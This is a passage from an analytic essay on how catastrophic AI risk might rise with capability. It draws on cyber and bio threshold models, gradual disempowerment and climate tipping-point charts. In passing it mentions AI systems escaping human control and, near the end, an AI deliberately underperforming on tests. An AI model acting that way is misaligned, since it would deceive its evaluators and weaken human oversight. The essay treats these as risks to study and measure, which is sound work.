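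The available tests disagree too. Models have reached the ceiling on some tests of planning knowledge, and they score about 52 percent on a virology test, compared with 22 percent for experts. Yet in Anthropic's trials of whether AI helps people through the whole process, the benefit rose only from 1.82 times to 1.97 times between two models, and the next model was slightly less helpful. Those trials were small, so the differences may be noise. We lack an estimate of how much AI helps at the stages that need materials, laboratory skill or a means of delivery. Without it, nobody can say where the biological step lies or how large it is, though it could be one of the largest in the sum.

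### What would bring the cliff back

Total risk rises smoothly only if the thresholds are spread out, the harms are similar in size, and the dangers are mostly independent.

Some evidence suggests that thresholds are spread out. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could complete a long cyberattack, but evaluators judged that none of the biological plans in its trial was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed. Even within hacking, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but its lead in finding them was less clear, according to one analysis that Anterola and colleagues cite.

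More general capability would move every domain forward at once. That alone wouldn't create a cliff, because the thresholds would stay 5 points apart, but a very large gain between two models would cross many of them together. In the example with equal steps, going from 25 to 75 points raises the hazard from 25 to 75 percent. The thresholds could also cluster if several dangers depended on the same missing ability, such as working reliably for weeks without help. If all 20 steps lay between 45 and 55 points, the hazard would rise from 3 percent at 45 to 97 percent at 55.

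The assumption that the dangers are similarly severe is much harder to defend. Suppose 19 dangers would each kill 100,000 people and one would kill all 8 billion. Even if the deadliest one were a thousand times less likely than each of the others, it would account for 81 percent of expected deaths. Perrier describes a more extreme case, in which losses are zero below the critical value and assumed to become enormous just above it. The chance of a very large loss is then almost the same as the chance of crossing that value, so adding milder dangers would do little to smooth the curve.

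The cyber model has this problem on a smaller scale. Only two of its ten pathways, attacks on critical infrastructure and on whole countries, cost more than $1 billion on average when they succeed. Together they contribute about $10 million of the $67.9 billion in total expected harm. In the model, AI-assisted attempts at these attacks have at most a 0.2 percent chance of success. If better AI models raised that to 10 percent, the rate assumed for attackers without AI, expected harm from these two pathways would rise about 60-fold, but the total would rise by less than 1 percent. Total expected harm can therefore rise smoothly even when catastrophic risk rises steeply.

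One failure can also trigger others. Anterola and colleagues treat their pathways as separate for simplicity, but point out that stolen passwords can lead to ransomware and that a compromised supplier can expose its customers to extortion. In the model with 20 steps, if crossing each threshold lowers all the remaining ones by 4 points, the last falls from 97.5 to 21.5, and all 20 are crossed within 19 points instead of 95. With a 5-point reduction, crossing the first threshold triggers all the others.

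Dangers can also rise together because they share a cause. Suppose a company offers a model like Mythos Preview only to vetted customers, and someone steals its weights and publishes them. By Anterola and colleagues' estimates, the extra harm from cyberattacks would rise from $0.32 billion to $135.8 billion a year, even though the model's capability hadn't changed. The adjustments for access behind these figures are guesses, but the mechanism is realistic, because publishing the weights would remove the company's controls on every kind of misuse at once.

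Automated AI research could speed up all the other dangers. Anterola and colleagues argue that defences might not keep up with faster progress and that new models might be harder to understand. They think no one can yet model the specific harms, so they propose a warning level based on speed. A model would reach it by making AI progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that progress before Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times as fast as the trend.

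Such an acceleration makes risk rise faster over time without changing the curve of risk against capability. Suppose capability grows by 1 point a month and thresholds are 5 points apart, so a new danger appears every five months. At 27.5 points, AI takes over AI research and progress becomes ten times as fast. The 14 remaining thresholds, which would have taken almost six years to cross, now take seven months. A four-month safety review would previously have finished before the next danger appeared, but at the new speed eight more would appear during the review.

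## Could catastrophe build up with no single decisive event?

Cyberattacks, engineered epidemics and escapes from human control are all events, and adding up the risks means counting each one separately. AI could also cause a catastrophe through many harms, each too small to count, or through a change so gradual that no event stands out.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two paths to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the decisive path, a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe abruptly. Her example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which takes over the world's resources to do so. On the accumulative path, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that wear down society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until even a modest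 shock can cause a collapse.

### How small harms could lead to collapse

In Kasirzadeh's account, different AI systems first cause local problems, for example in one market or one country's politics. These problems spread to whatever depends on the part that failed, and then make each other worse. As they do, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the damage.

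Her illustration is a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals can break into household devices almost anywhere. Civilisation survives all of this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot, and distrust prevents a coordinated response. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

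A simple model with invented numbers shows how this kind of risk can grow while AI's capability stays the same. Suppose society's resilience starts at 100 points. Each year, harms from AI remove 5 points and repairs restore 2. Society collapses if the year's worst shock exceeds its remaining resilience. Shocks average 10 points and follow an exponential distribution, so large ones are rare.

| Year | Resilience | Chance of collapse that year |
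|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 70 | 0.09% |
| 20 | 40 | 1.8% |
| 30 | 10 | 37% |

This society has a 93 percent chance of getting through year 20 without a collapse, but only a 20 percent chance of getting through year 30. If repairs restored 5 points a year instead of 2, they would keep up with the harm, so resilience would stay at 100 and the risk would never rise.

The model also helps answer one objection to the distinction, which is that the accumulative path still ends in a shock that looks decisive. Society would survive a 50-point shock in year 10 but not in year 20, so the erosion is as much a cause of the collapse as the shock is. A 120-point shock would destroy society in any year, regardless of erosion. The two paths are therefore two ends of a range. Kasirzadeh's scenario lies between them, because an attack on three continents' power grids would badly damage even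 a healthy society.

It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, but Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class it as catastrophic rather than existential because recovery was possible. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilisations, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered from COVID-19 too, so while the pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread fast, it is poor evidence that the harm can be permanent.

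### Losing influence without a shock

Jan Kulveit's essay on continuity described people ending up powerless among almost perfectly aligned systems. He and his colleagues later developed that idea in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes a path to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people control them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

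A gradual catastrophe would probably start in the economy. As AI becomes better and cheaper than human workers and managers, companies replace them or lose business to competitors that do. People lose their wages and their part in economic decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows this path to a point where people cannot afford basic needs. The path starts with general-purpose AI that people may welcome for its benefits, so much of the work of managing the risk has to come later, as society adopts the technology.

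Culture changes as AI produces more of what people read and watch, and some of that material may exploit human weaknesses. Until now, a society whose beliefs ruined its own people would lose the workers it depended on, which limited how harmful its culture could become, but that limit disappears once AI does the work.

The state also has less reason to look after its citizens. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. A government run by AI might be very efficient and still leave citizens with no real say.

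Each of these changes makes the others harder to stop. If voters want the government to protect jobs, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing laws and public opinion. Weaker laws let them replace more workers, which makes the companies richer and leaves voters with less bargaining power.

Catastrophe could build up gradually even if no AI system seeks power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists three forms of disempowerment from earlier work by Bales. AI could dominate people, make them less able to get what they want, or play the main role in deciding humanity's future. Only the first requires AI to deliberately exercise power over people.

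### Would the owners of AI lose control too?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that the proposed mechanism is not concrete enough. People who lose their wages could still own the companies, land and computers, and AI could invest the income for them. Governments could tax any wages that AI systems earned. Consumers with money would still decide which culture succeeds. According to the notes, most people might lose power, but it is hard to see how the few who run the leading states and AI companies would. If alignment were solved, those leaders could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to coordinate. By the notes' estimate, everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

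Duvenaud argues in his interview with Rob Wiblin that ownership may not be enough to protect people. English aristocrats owned the land and saw change coming, but they still lost out.

The notes themselves describe how owners could lose. AI systems that pursue their own goals might also give their users a competitive advantage, so people who insist on control would fall behind. As an invented example, suppose careful owners start with half the world's wealth and earn 5 percent a year, while careless owners earn 10 percent on the other half. After 30 years, the careful owners are more than four times as rich as before, but their share of the total has fallen from 50 to 20 percent.

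The argument for gradual disempowerment works only if giving up control to AI pays better than keeping it. But an owner with a fully aligned AI could stop supervising it, earn the higher return and still get what they wanted. Gradual disempowerment of everyone therefore seems to require AI that is aligned well enough not to seize power, but so imperfectly that its decisions drift away from what people want. According to the notes, this partial alignment might not last, because people could use millions of AI systems to improve it.

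### A point of no return

A loss of influence can contain a threshold even if it looks gradual on every measure. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI or temporarily delegating decisions to it is not enough. The threshold is the moment when reversal becomes impossible, which could pass without any visible change. For example, elections could continue as before but no longer affect anything important.

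Suppose people start with 100 points of influence, lose 2 points a year, and need at least 40 to reverse the trend. They fall to 40 in year 30. If a reform takes ten years to pass and take effect, they have to start by year 20, while they still have 60 points. Year 21 would look much like year 19, so if they missed the deadline, they would find out only when the reform failed. Even then, they might blame the reform itself rather than the late start.

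*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same problem for armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people have ceded authority. It notes that Kulveit and colleagues made finding such thresholds a research priority. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds for accumulating harms lie. Nobody has measured a point of no return, and the case for one is so far an argument about how institutions work.

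### Time spent at one level of capability

If catastrophe builds up gradually, the yearly risk depends on more than AI's capability. It can keep rising even if capability is frozen at its present level, because people continue to hand over work to AI and lose the ability to take it back.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this for human skills. Let H be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and D the share of tasks that they delegate to AI. Then

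rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which requires practice and is faster for people who already have some skill. The second represents forgetting, which speeds up with delegation. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε = 0.01 lets people relearn a little even if they have no skill left. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are delegating too.

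Under full delegation there is no learning, and skill decays exponentially. Park and colleagues estimated the decay rate, β, from earlier studies, including one in which experienced doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell by 21 percent after 12 weeks of working with it. At the estimated rates, full delegation would halve a doctor's skill in about 35 weeks and an airline pilot's in about 29 years. The pilot estimate is crude because it treats a 38 percent failure rate on a test as a 38 percent loss of skill.

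They then simulated 100 people at different fixed levels of AI capability, where 1 means as good as a human expert.

| AI capability | Skill that people keep |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Over 80% |
| 0.85 | 59% |
| 0.90 | 16% |
| 0.95 | Under 5% |

A small change in capability can greatly change the outcome, but people reach that outcome slowly. On four professional tests, the average score relative to human experts rose from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 to 0.86 for GPT-4. If the theoretical model were right, AI would have crossed the threshold in 2023, and tests of human skill that year would have shown almost no effect. A less favourable estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result lowers its average to 0.83, just below the threshold, but later AI models are well above it.

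Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis, because the data support their estimates of how fast skills fade but not the sudden collapse. The loss is also not strictly irreversible, because skill in the equation always grows back once people stop delegating. However, someone with 1 percent of full skill relearns about 13 times more slowly than someone with 50 percent. For a society that needed the skill within a year, that delay might be as bad as a permanent loss.

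One possible way to adapt is to require people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI. In the model, at a capability of 0.90, this almost doubles the skill they keep, from 16 to 31 percent. But they still lose 69 percent of their skill, and an employer that imposed the rule would bear a cost that its competitors did not.

### Would people notice and push back?

People can lose a skill without losing influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for something more worrying, namely signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values.

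Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could be because different users were giving feedback. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

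The ratings matter for gradual disempowerment because they suggest that people may not object at the time, and that companies competing for approval could have a reason to offer more of what people rate highly. But the data cover only individuals, so they cannot show whether people are losing influence over economies or governments.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would notice a slide towards catastrophe and fight back. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for modelling only feedbacks that make matters worse and leaving out serious opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Hollywood's writers organised in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries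 to fare differently. The European Union, for example, may be better able to cushion job losses than the United States.

Jedlička's criticism is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh does describe citizens resisting surveillance, but in her account governments respond with more of it. Jedlička also notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. His examples show that people resist new technology, but not that they can stop it. Differences between countries offer some protection, since other countries need not repeat one country's mistakes, but competition could also put the more cautious countries at a disadvantage.

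Resistance to AI could arrive suddenly. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in which people's expectation of superhuman AI becomes influential enough to redirect its development before it exists. A gradual rise in AI's influence could then end in an abrupt halt, or in a conflict that AI's opponents lose.

The timing of any resistance matters because strikes work only while employers need the workers. Early on, workers have that power but little proof that they are losing anything permanent. By the time the proof is clear, AI may be doing their jobs, leaving them able to protest but not to strike. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many people living on a government income might feel forced to become full-time activists, because persuading the government would be their only way to get ahead.

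## How does climate science chart a risk that contains tipping points?

Climate change combines several patterns of risk that people debate separately for AI. Some damage grows steadily as the planet warms, parts of the climate could collapse beyond a certain temperature, and some losses would be permanent but take thousands of years to unfold. Since 2001, climate scientists have tried to show all of these on one chart that governments can use.

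### What makes a tipping element

Timothy Lenton and colleagues listed nine "tipping elements" in *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (2008). These are parts of the climate system, at least about 1,000 kilometres across, that a small extra disturbance could push into a different state. The list included the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and Arctic summer sea ice. Lenton's group worried that society might be "lulled into a false sense of security by smooth projections" of global change.

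Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence again in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* and identified 16 parts of the climate with tipping points. By their definition, a part of the climate has a tipping point if, beyond some level of warming, change in it becomes self-sustaining and has substantial, widespread effects.

A change keeps itself going if the feedback is strong enough, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If every tonne of melting ice causes another g tonnes to melt, the total is 1 + g + g² + … tonnes, which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is below 1. A g of 0.5 doubles the original melting and a g of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, but the melting eventually stops in both cases, whereas it continues if g is 1 or more.

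Most climate feedbacks never get strong enough to sustain themselves. When Arctic sea ice melts in summer, the dark water absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice, but the ocean also loses more heat, which limits the effect. Summer ice has declined linearly with cumulative emissions. Armstrong McKay's group therefore removed it from their list of tipping elements and called this kind of feedback "threshold-free".

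As the surface of Greenland's ice sheet melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. The central estimate is that this becomes self-sustaining at 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Cooling the planet to 1.4°C of warming after a collapse would not bring the ice back, because ice spreads over the whole island only below about 0.3 to 0.5°C. Tipping points are usually irreversible in this way, but the definition requires neither irreversibility nor speed. Greenland's collapse would probably take about 10,000 years.

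The table gives estimates for four elements, in degrees above pre-industrial temperatures. The 2025 figures come from *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues), a chapter of a report by a large group of scientists.

| Element | Threshold in 2022 (range) | Threshold in 2025 | Time the change would take (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1–2) | 1.2°C (1–1.5) | About 10 years |
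| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | Range widened to 0.8–3.4°C | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6) | Lower end cut to 1.5°C | 100 years (50–200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8) | No figure | 50 years (15–300) |

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools and sinks. Rain and meltwater can weaken the circulation by making the surface water less salty and so less dense. The estimated range of warming that could tip it starts at about today's level and extends far beyond the 2.6°C that the 2022 assessment gave for current policies.

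The Amazon's threshold depends on deforestation as well as temperature. The forest recycles about a third of the basin's rain, so clearing part of it dries out the rest. In one set of simulations that the 2025 chapter cites, dieback begins at 3.7 to 4.0°C without deforestation, but at 1.5 to 1.9°C once people have cleared 22 to 28 percent of the forest. Any single temperature threshold for the Amazon therefore depends on assumptions about logging and farming, much as a danger level for AI depends on assumptions about safeguards.

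### Many tipping points without one cliff

If the central estimates from 2022 are right, 4 of the 16 tipping points lie at 1.5°C, 7 at or below 2°C, 9 at or below 3°C and 14 at or below 4°C. The last two are at 6.3 and 7.5°C. Total damage could therefore climb in steps, without any one temperature at which everything collapses. The steps would be uneven, because half of the tipping points fall at two temperatures, 1.5 and 4°C.

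Tipping elements also differ in the size of their effects, which depends on whether one measures global or regional temperature. None of the nine elements with global effects would change the world's average temperature by more than about 0.6°C. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would cool the world by about 0.5°C on average, but some regions by 4 to 10°C.

Local thresholds can disappear at the global scale, as they do with permafrost. When this permanently frozen ground thaws, slopes slump and lakes form, and a patch that has started to thaw this way can continue on its own. But different patches reach that stage at different levels of warming. Armstrong McKay and colleagues expect the total thaw worldwide to rise almost in proportion to temperature, so they count permafrost as a tipping system regionally but not globally.

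Coral reefs also tip locally, but many reach their limits at about the same temperature, so their local thresholds add up to a regional one. Hot water makes corals expel the algae they live on, and if the heat returns before they recover, they die and other algae can take over the reef. A marine heatwave can do this along 1,000 kilometres of coast at once.

A threshold can also be hard to see when the change that follows is slow. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres. If it melted over 10,000 years, the sea would rise by an average of 0.7 millimetres a year. The loss could become unavoidable within a decade, yet a chart of yearly damage would hardly change. Every extra fraction of a degree still matters past the threshold because it speeds up the collapse, which could take as little as about 1,000 years and raise the sea by an average of 7 millimetres a year.

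Interactions between the tipping elements could bring back a sharp threshold in the overall risk. For example, meltwater from Greenland can weaken the Atlantic circulation. The 2025 chapter assesses 20 such links and finds most of them destabilising, although a few may be stabilising, such as the effect of an Atlantic collapse on part of the Amazon. The thresholds in the table don't account for these links. Armstrong McKay and colleagues think the links lower the thresholds overall and, in the worst case, might produce a tipping point for the whole planet.

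### How to make a burning ember

In 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define the word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, responded in 2001 with a diagram now known as the burning embers. It has a coloured bar for each kind of risk, and the bars darken as the temperature rises. *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020) traces how the IPCC has made the diagram since then.

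The work starts with choosing what to be concerned about. The 2001 team decided that no single measure, such as money, could cover all the risks that matter for policy. They settled on five "reasons for concern":

- harm to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs and Indigenous communities
- extreme weather
- the distribution of harm, since poorer countries are often more vulnerable
- total harm worldwide, including economic losses
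- large-scale singular events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet

Most of the tipping elements belong under the last heading, but coral reefs belong under the first, so the bars do not separate abrupt risks from gradual ones.

The IPCC charted risk against the rise in global average surface temperature since pre-industrial times, because researchers had already related many impacts to it and because it depends on greenhouse gas concentrations. A temperature axis can't show how fast the warming happens, though. The same 2°C can carry less risk if it comes slowly, because people and ecosystems have more time to adapt.

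Then the bars need colours. The 2001 team left out green because it might suggest safety. The IPCC added purple in its fifth assessment, in 2014, which also tightened the definitions:

| Colour | Level of risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | No impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change |
| Yellow | Moderate | Detectable impacts, attributable to climate change with at least medium confidence |
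| Red | High | Severe and widespread impacts |
| Purple | Very high | Severe impacts that may be irreversible and exceed people's ability to adapt |

The hardest part is deciding where one colour turns into the next. In 2001, the chapter's authors discussed the literature at their meetings until they agreed, and kept no systematic record of how they got there. Critics objected that nobody could reproduce the result. A 2019 IPCC report on land used a much stricter procedure, with eight experts from different fields and regions:

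1. They gathered evidence from over 300 articles in a shared database and agreed on what each level meant. One criterion for moderate risk, for example, was harm to fewer than a million people.
2. Each expert privately gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the temperature at which each colour should change, with reasons.
3. Everyone saw the anonymised results and could revise their own.
4. A facilitator led a discussion of each transition until the group agreed.

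The experts' estimates of the risk to stable food supplies moved closer together between the two private rounds on two of the three transitions, but hardly moved on the change from moderate to high risk. Anonymous rounds can stop a dominant colleague from swaying the group, but they don't make experts agree when the evidence is ambiguous.

The 2014 report also began to attach confidence ratings to the transitions, and *IPCC reasons for concern regarding climate change risks* (O'Neill, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2017) developed these ratings further. Each rating depends on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. The change from white to yellow for extreme weather was rated high confidence because many studies had linked observed events to climate change. Transitions for large-scale singular events were rated only medium confidence because nobody knew how soon the ice sheets would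 melt. Experts can usually raise their confidence by making a transition wider, but a narrow range is more useful to policymakers, so the land report's panel had to balance the two.

The diagram is a poor guide to the shape of a risk because the blurred edges between its colours are ambiguous. An edge that runs from 1.5 to 2.5°C could mean either that harm grows steadily over that range or that it jumps at one temperature within it and experts don't know which. The confidence rating doesn't show which is meant, since experts could be very confident of either.

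### How the embers moved

Later reports have generally placed each colour at lower temperatures. The average midpoint between moderate and high risk fell from 2.85°C in the 2001 report to 1.5°C in an update based on the 2007 report. The largest change was for large-scale singular events. In 2001, the experts thought this risk became high at about 5.5°C. By 2018, the IPCC put the start of high risk below 2°C.

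Zommers and colleagues attribute most of the changes to new research. Scientists learned that ice sheets had shrunk substantially during a warm period over 100,000 years ago, when the planet was no more than 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. More recent observations suggested that West Antarctica's ice was already in the early stages of instability. Anyone who used the 2001 diagram to plan for 4°C of warming would have badly underestimated the danger to the ice sheets.

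The colours can also move because the method changes. For extreme weather, the transitions were at slightly higher temperatures in 2014 than in the previous assessment, probably in part because a new rule required yellow to reflect impacts that scientists can attribute to climate change. The panel changed as well. Only two of the nineteen people who wrote the relevant chapter in 2007 had worked on it in 2001. Zommers and colleagues want standard procedures so that readers can tell whether the science or the panel has changed.

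### Does the phrase "tipping point" help?

Climate scientists do not agree on what a tipping point is. The British Academy's *Tackling tipping points* explains that the writer Malcolm Gladwell took his idea of a tipping point from the spread of infections, while ecologists borrowed theirs from a different branch of mathematics. The IPCC defined tipping points as irreversible in one report and dropped that requirement in another. In 2016, Robert Kopp and colleagues reserved the term for abrupt changes, which would exclude the collapse of an ice sheet.

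Kopp and a larger group went further in *"Tipping points" confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024). They argued that the phrase oversimplifies very different processes and leads people to confuse temperature targets with properties of the climate, and that thresholds this uncertain and abstract do little to make people act.

The list's history gives the critics some support. By 2022, three of the nine elements listed in 2008 had been dropped: Arctic summer sea ice, the El Niño cycle and the Indian monsoon. Barents Sea ice was added in 2022 and dropped by 2025. But researchers could make these corrections because they had a definition strict enough to test each element against.

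The main argument for keeping the phrase "tipping point" is that describing climate change as purely gradual also misleads people. The University of Exeter's *Governance of Earth system tipping points* (2025) treats a threshold as the point at which a system becomes committed to change, which makes it fundamentally different from climate change as people usually understand it. A government that plans to exceed a temperature target and then cool the planet needs to know which losses it could not undo. The phrase is much more useful for a particular system with a known feedback, such as Greenland's ice, than for "the climate", for which no one has found a single threshold.

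In the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, drawing on IPCC reports that showed risks rising beyond 1.5 or 2°C. This target is easy to confuse with a physical threshold because the 2022 assessment later put its central estimates for four tipping points at the same figure. But its range for Greenland began at 0.8°C, so 1.4°C was not safe. Armstrong McKay and colleagues also think the ice sheets might survive warming above 1.5°C if temperatures fell back below that level soon enough, probably within decades.

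A similar misunderstanding arose over coral reefs in October 2025, when the Global Tipping Points report came out. Science Media Centre Spain ran the headline *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025). The coral researchers were more careful in a Q&A on the report's website, Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*: "We're not saying everything is now lost. It's a process." They said that reefs were reaching a dangerous tipping point, that some would decline sooner than others, and that conservation could still help. Warming had already passed 1.2°C, the central estimate for the reefs' tipping point, by 2023. The researchers made the stronger statement two years later because a record bleaching event had exposed over 80 percent of reefs to dangerous heat and because 1.5°C now looked much closer.

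People could make the same mistake with AI policy. California's law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, but a model just below that threshold is not known to be any safer than one just above it.

### What an ember chart for AI would need

An ember chart for AI would let readers compare dangers without adding them up into one number. Parts of it already exist. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings work somewhat like colours, though OpenAI defines them itself and applies them to its own models. The chart could also draw on the expert estimates by Murray and colleagues and the warning levels proposed by Anterola and colleagues.

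The chart would first need a capability axis. METR's time horizon is the closest equivalent to temperature for AI, but it is unreliable for the longest tasks. Another option is to give each risk its own axis, such as a hacking test for cyberattacks and a virology test for biological weapons. The IPCC has similarly plotted some of its burning-ember bars against sea level or carbon dioxide instead of temperature. But readers could then no longer draw one line across all the bars to show where AI is today.

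The risk categories could follow the dangers that researchers already study separately: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research and the gradual loss of human influence. In 2014, IPCC authors listed 102 key risks, grouped them into eight themes and related the themes to the five reasons for concern. A panel that starts from a long list is less likely to overlook a risk that doesn't fit a familiar category.

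Everyone would also have to measure from the same baseline. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* gave the 2008 threshold for the Atlantic circulation as 3 to 5°C of warming, while the 2022 assessment quotes it as 3.5 to 5.5°C, probably because one counts from the late twentieth century and the other from pre-industrial times. For AI, the baseline might be the harm that people could do with the internet and ordinary software but no language model. If one panel used that baseline and another used last year's models, they could give the same system different colours even if they agreed about what it can do.

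A chart of AI risk should show its assumptions about safeguards separately, as a 2019 IPCC report on the oceans did for sea-level rise. The report scored the risk in four kinds of coastal area, such as large cities and atoll islands, adding points for hazards and exposure and subtracting them for measures such as building sea walls or moving people away. It drew one bar for small additional efforts to adapt and another for the greatest possible effort. A chart for AI could likewise have one bar for a model that anyone can download and another for a closely guarded one.

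The table sketches how this might look for cyberattacks, using the UK AI Security Institute's two simulated networks as the axis. The ratings are invented to show the format.

| | Cannot finish The Last Ones | Finishes it in some runs | Always solves Zero Energy | Also beats an active security team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users, strong safeguards | Undetectable | Moderate | Moderate | High |
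| Anyone can download it | Moderate | High | Very high | Very high |
| Confidence | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

The gap between the first two rows shows how much protection safeguards and restricted access provide. If someone stole a model and published it, it would move from the first row to the second. Confidence is lowest on the right because a panel would have to guess how much difference a security team makes, since neither test network had one watching it.

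The IPCC's colour definitions would also need changing. Yellow requires impacts that scientists can already detect, which works for heatwaves and probably for cybercrime. A risk such as the permanent loss of human control may cause no detectable harm until it is too late, and under the IPCC's rule its bar could stay white until then. An AI panel would have to colour the bar using evidence of dangerous capabilities or behaviour, before any harm occurs. For biological weapons, where Anterola and colleagues could not set a warning level, much of the bar should perhaps be the grey that Zommers and colleagues use for temperatures a report did not assess.

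Finally, the panel would need rules for eliciting judgements. The land report's private rounds and written reasons would work well for AI too. So would the "classical model", which tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. This method suits AI because experts could forecast test results and find out within months who was right. Choosing the experts would be harder than in climate science, because many of those who know the newest systems best have a financial interest in which colours the panel chooses. Zommers and colleagues recommend a moderator who is neither an author nor one of the experts, and an AI panel would need one even more.

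### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that temperature is a physical quantity, while AI capability has no agreed scale. Scientists in different countries can measure temperature consistently, half a degree is the same amount anywhere on the scale, and one measurement applies to every bar on the chart. Ten points on an AI test may be a small improvement in one range and a huge one in another, and once models get full marks, the test can't show which is better. A model can also be excellent at hacking and mediocre at laboratory biology, so no single number can place it on every bar.

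Climate scientists can also check their thresholds against the past. Part of Greenland's ice sheet collapsed between 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, when the world may have been up to 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. AI researchers have no such record for superhuman AI. They also have to consider that an AI system might deliberately do badly on a test, whereas measuring an ice sheet doesn't change how it behaves.

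The IPCC took 17 years to lower the danger level for ice sheets and other singular events from about 5.5°C to below 2°C. OpenAI's models, by contrast, mastered Zero Energy within a single generation. If an AI panel took a year to agree on the colours of its risk chart, developers could already have replaced the models on it by the time it was published.

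## When does a known threshold make cooperation self-enforcing?

Even if everyone agreed where danger begins, someone would have to make sacrifices to avoid it. A country that cuts its emissions, for example, bears the full cost but shares the benefit with every other country, so each would rather let others cut. A sharp, known threshold can give each country a selfish reason to do its part. Most of the theory and experiments come from climate economics, but the reasoning applies to any group of rivals, including AI developers.

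### The game without a threshold

Suppose N players each choose how many units to contribute to a common effort. For each unit, the contributor gives up c, and every player, including the contributor, receives b. The contributor receives less than they gave up (b < c), but the group as a whole receives more (Nb > c).

With ten players, c = 1 and b = 0.2, if everyone contributes 10 units, each player pays 10 and receives 20, a gain of 10. But a player who contributes nothing while the other nine contribute 10 each gains 18. The game is a prisoner's dilemma. Contributing a unit leaves the contributor c − b worse off, whatever the others do, so selfish players contribute nothing and gain nothing.

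### What the threshold changes

Now suppose that every player loses X if total contributions fall short of a known threshold. Let q be an equal share of the threshold, and suppose everyone contributes exactly that. A player who cuts to zero saves cq in costs, gives up bq in benefits, and makes the whole group miss the threshold. The cut therefore saves (c − b)q and costs X, and nobody gains by making it if

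X ≥ (c − b)q

A smaller cut is no better, because it saves less and still triggers the full loss. When the condition holds, equal contributions are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own contribution.

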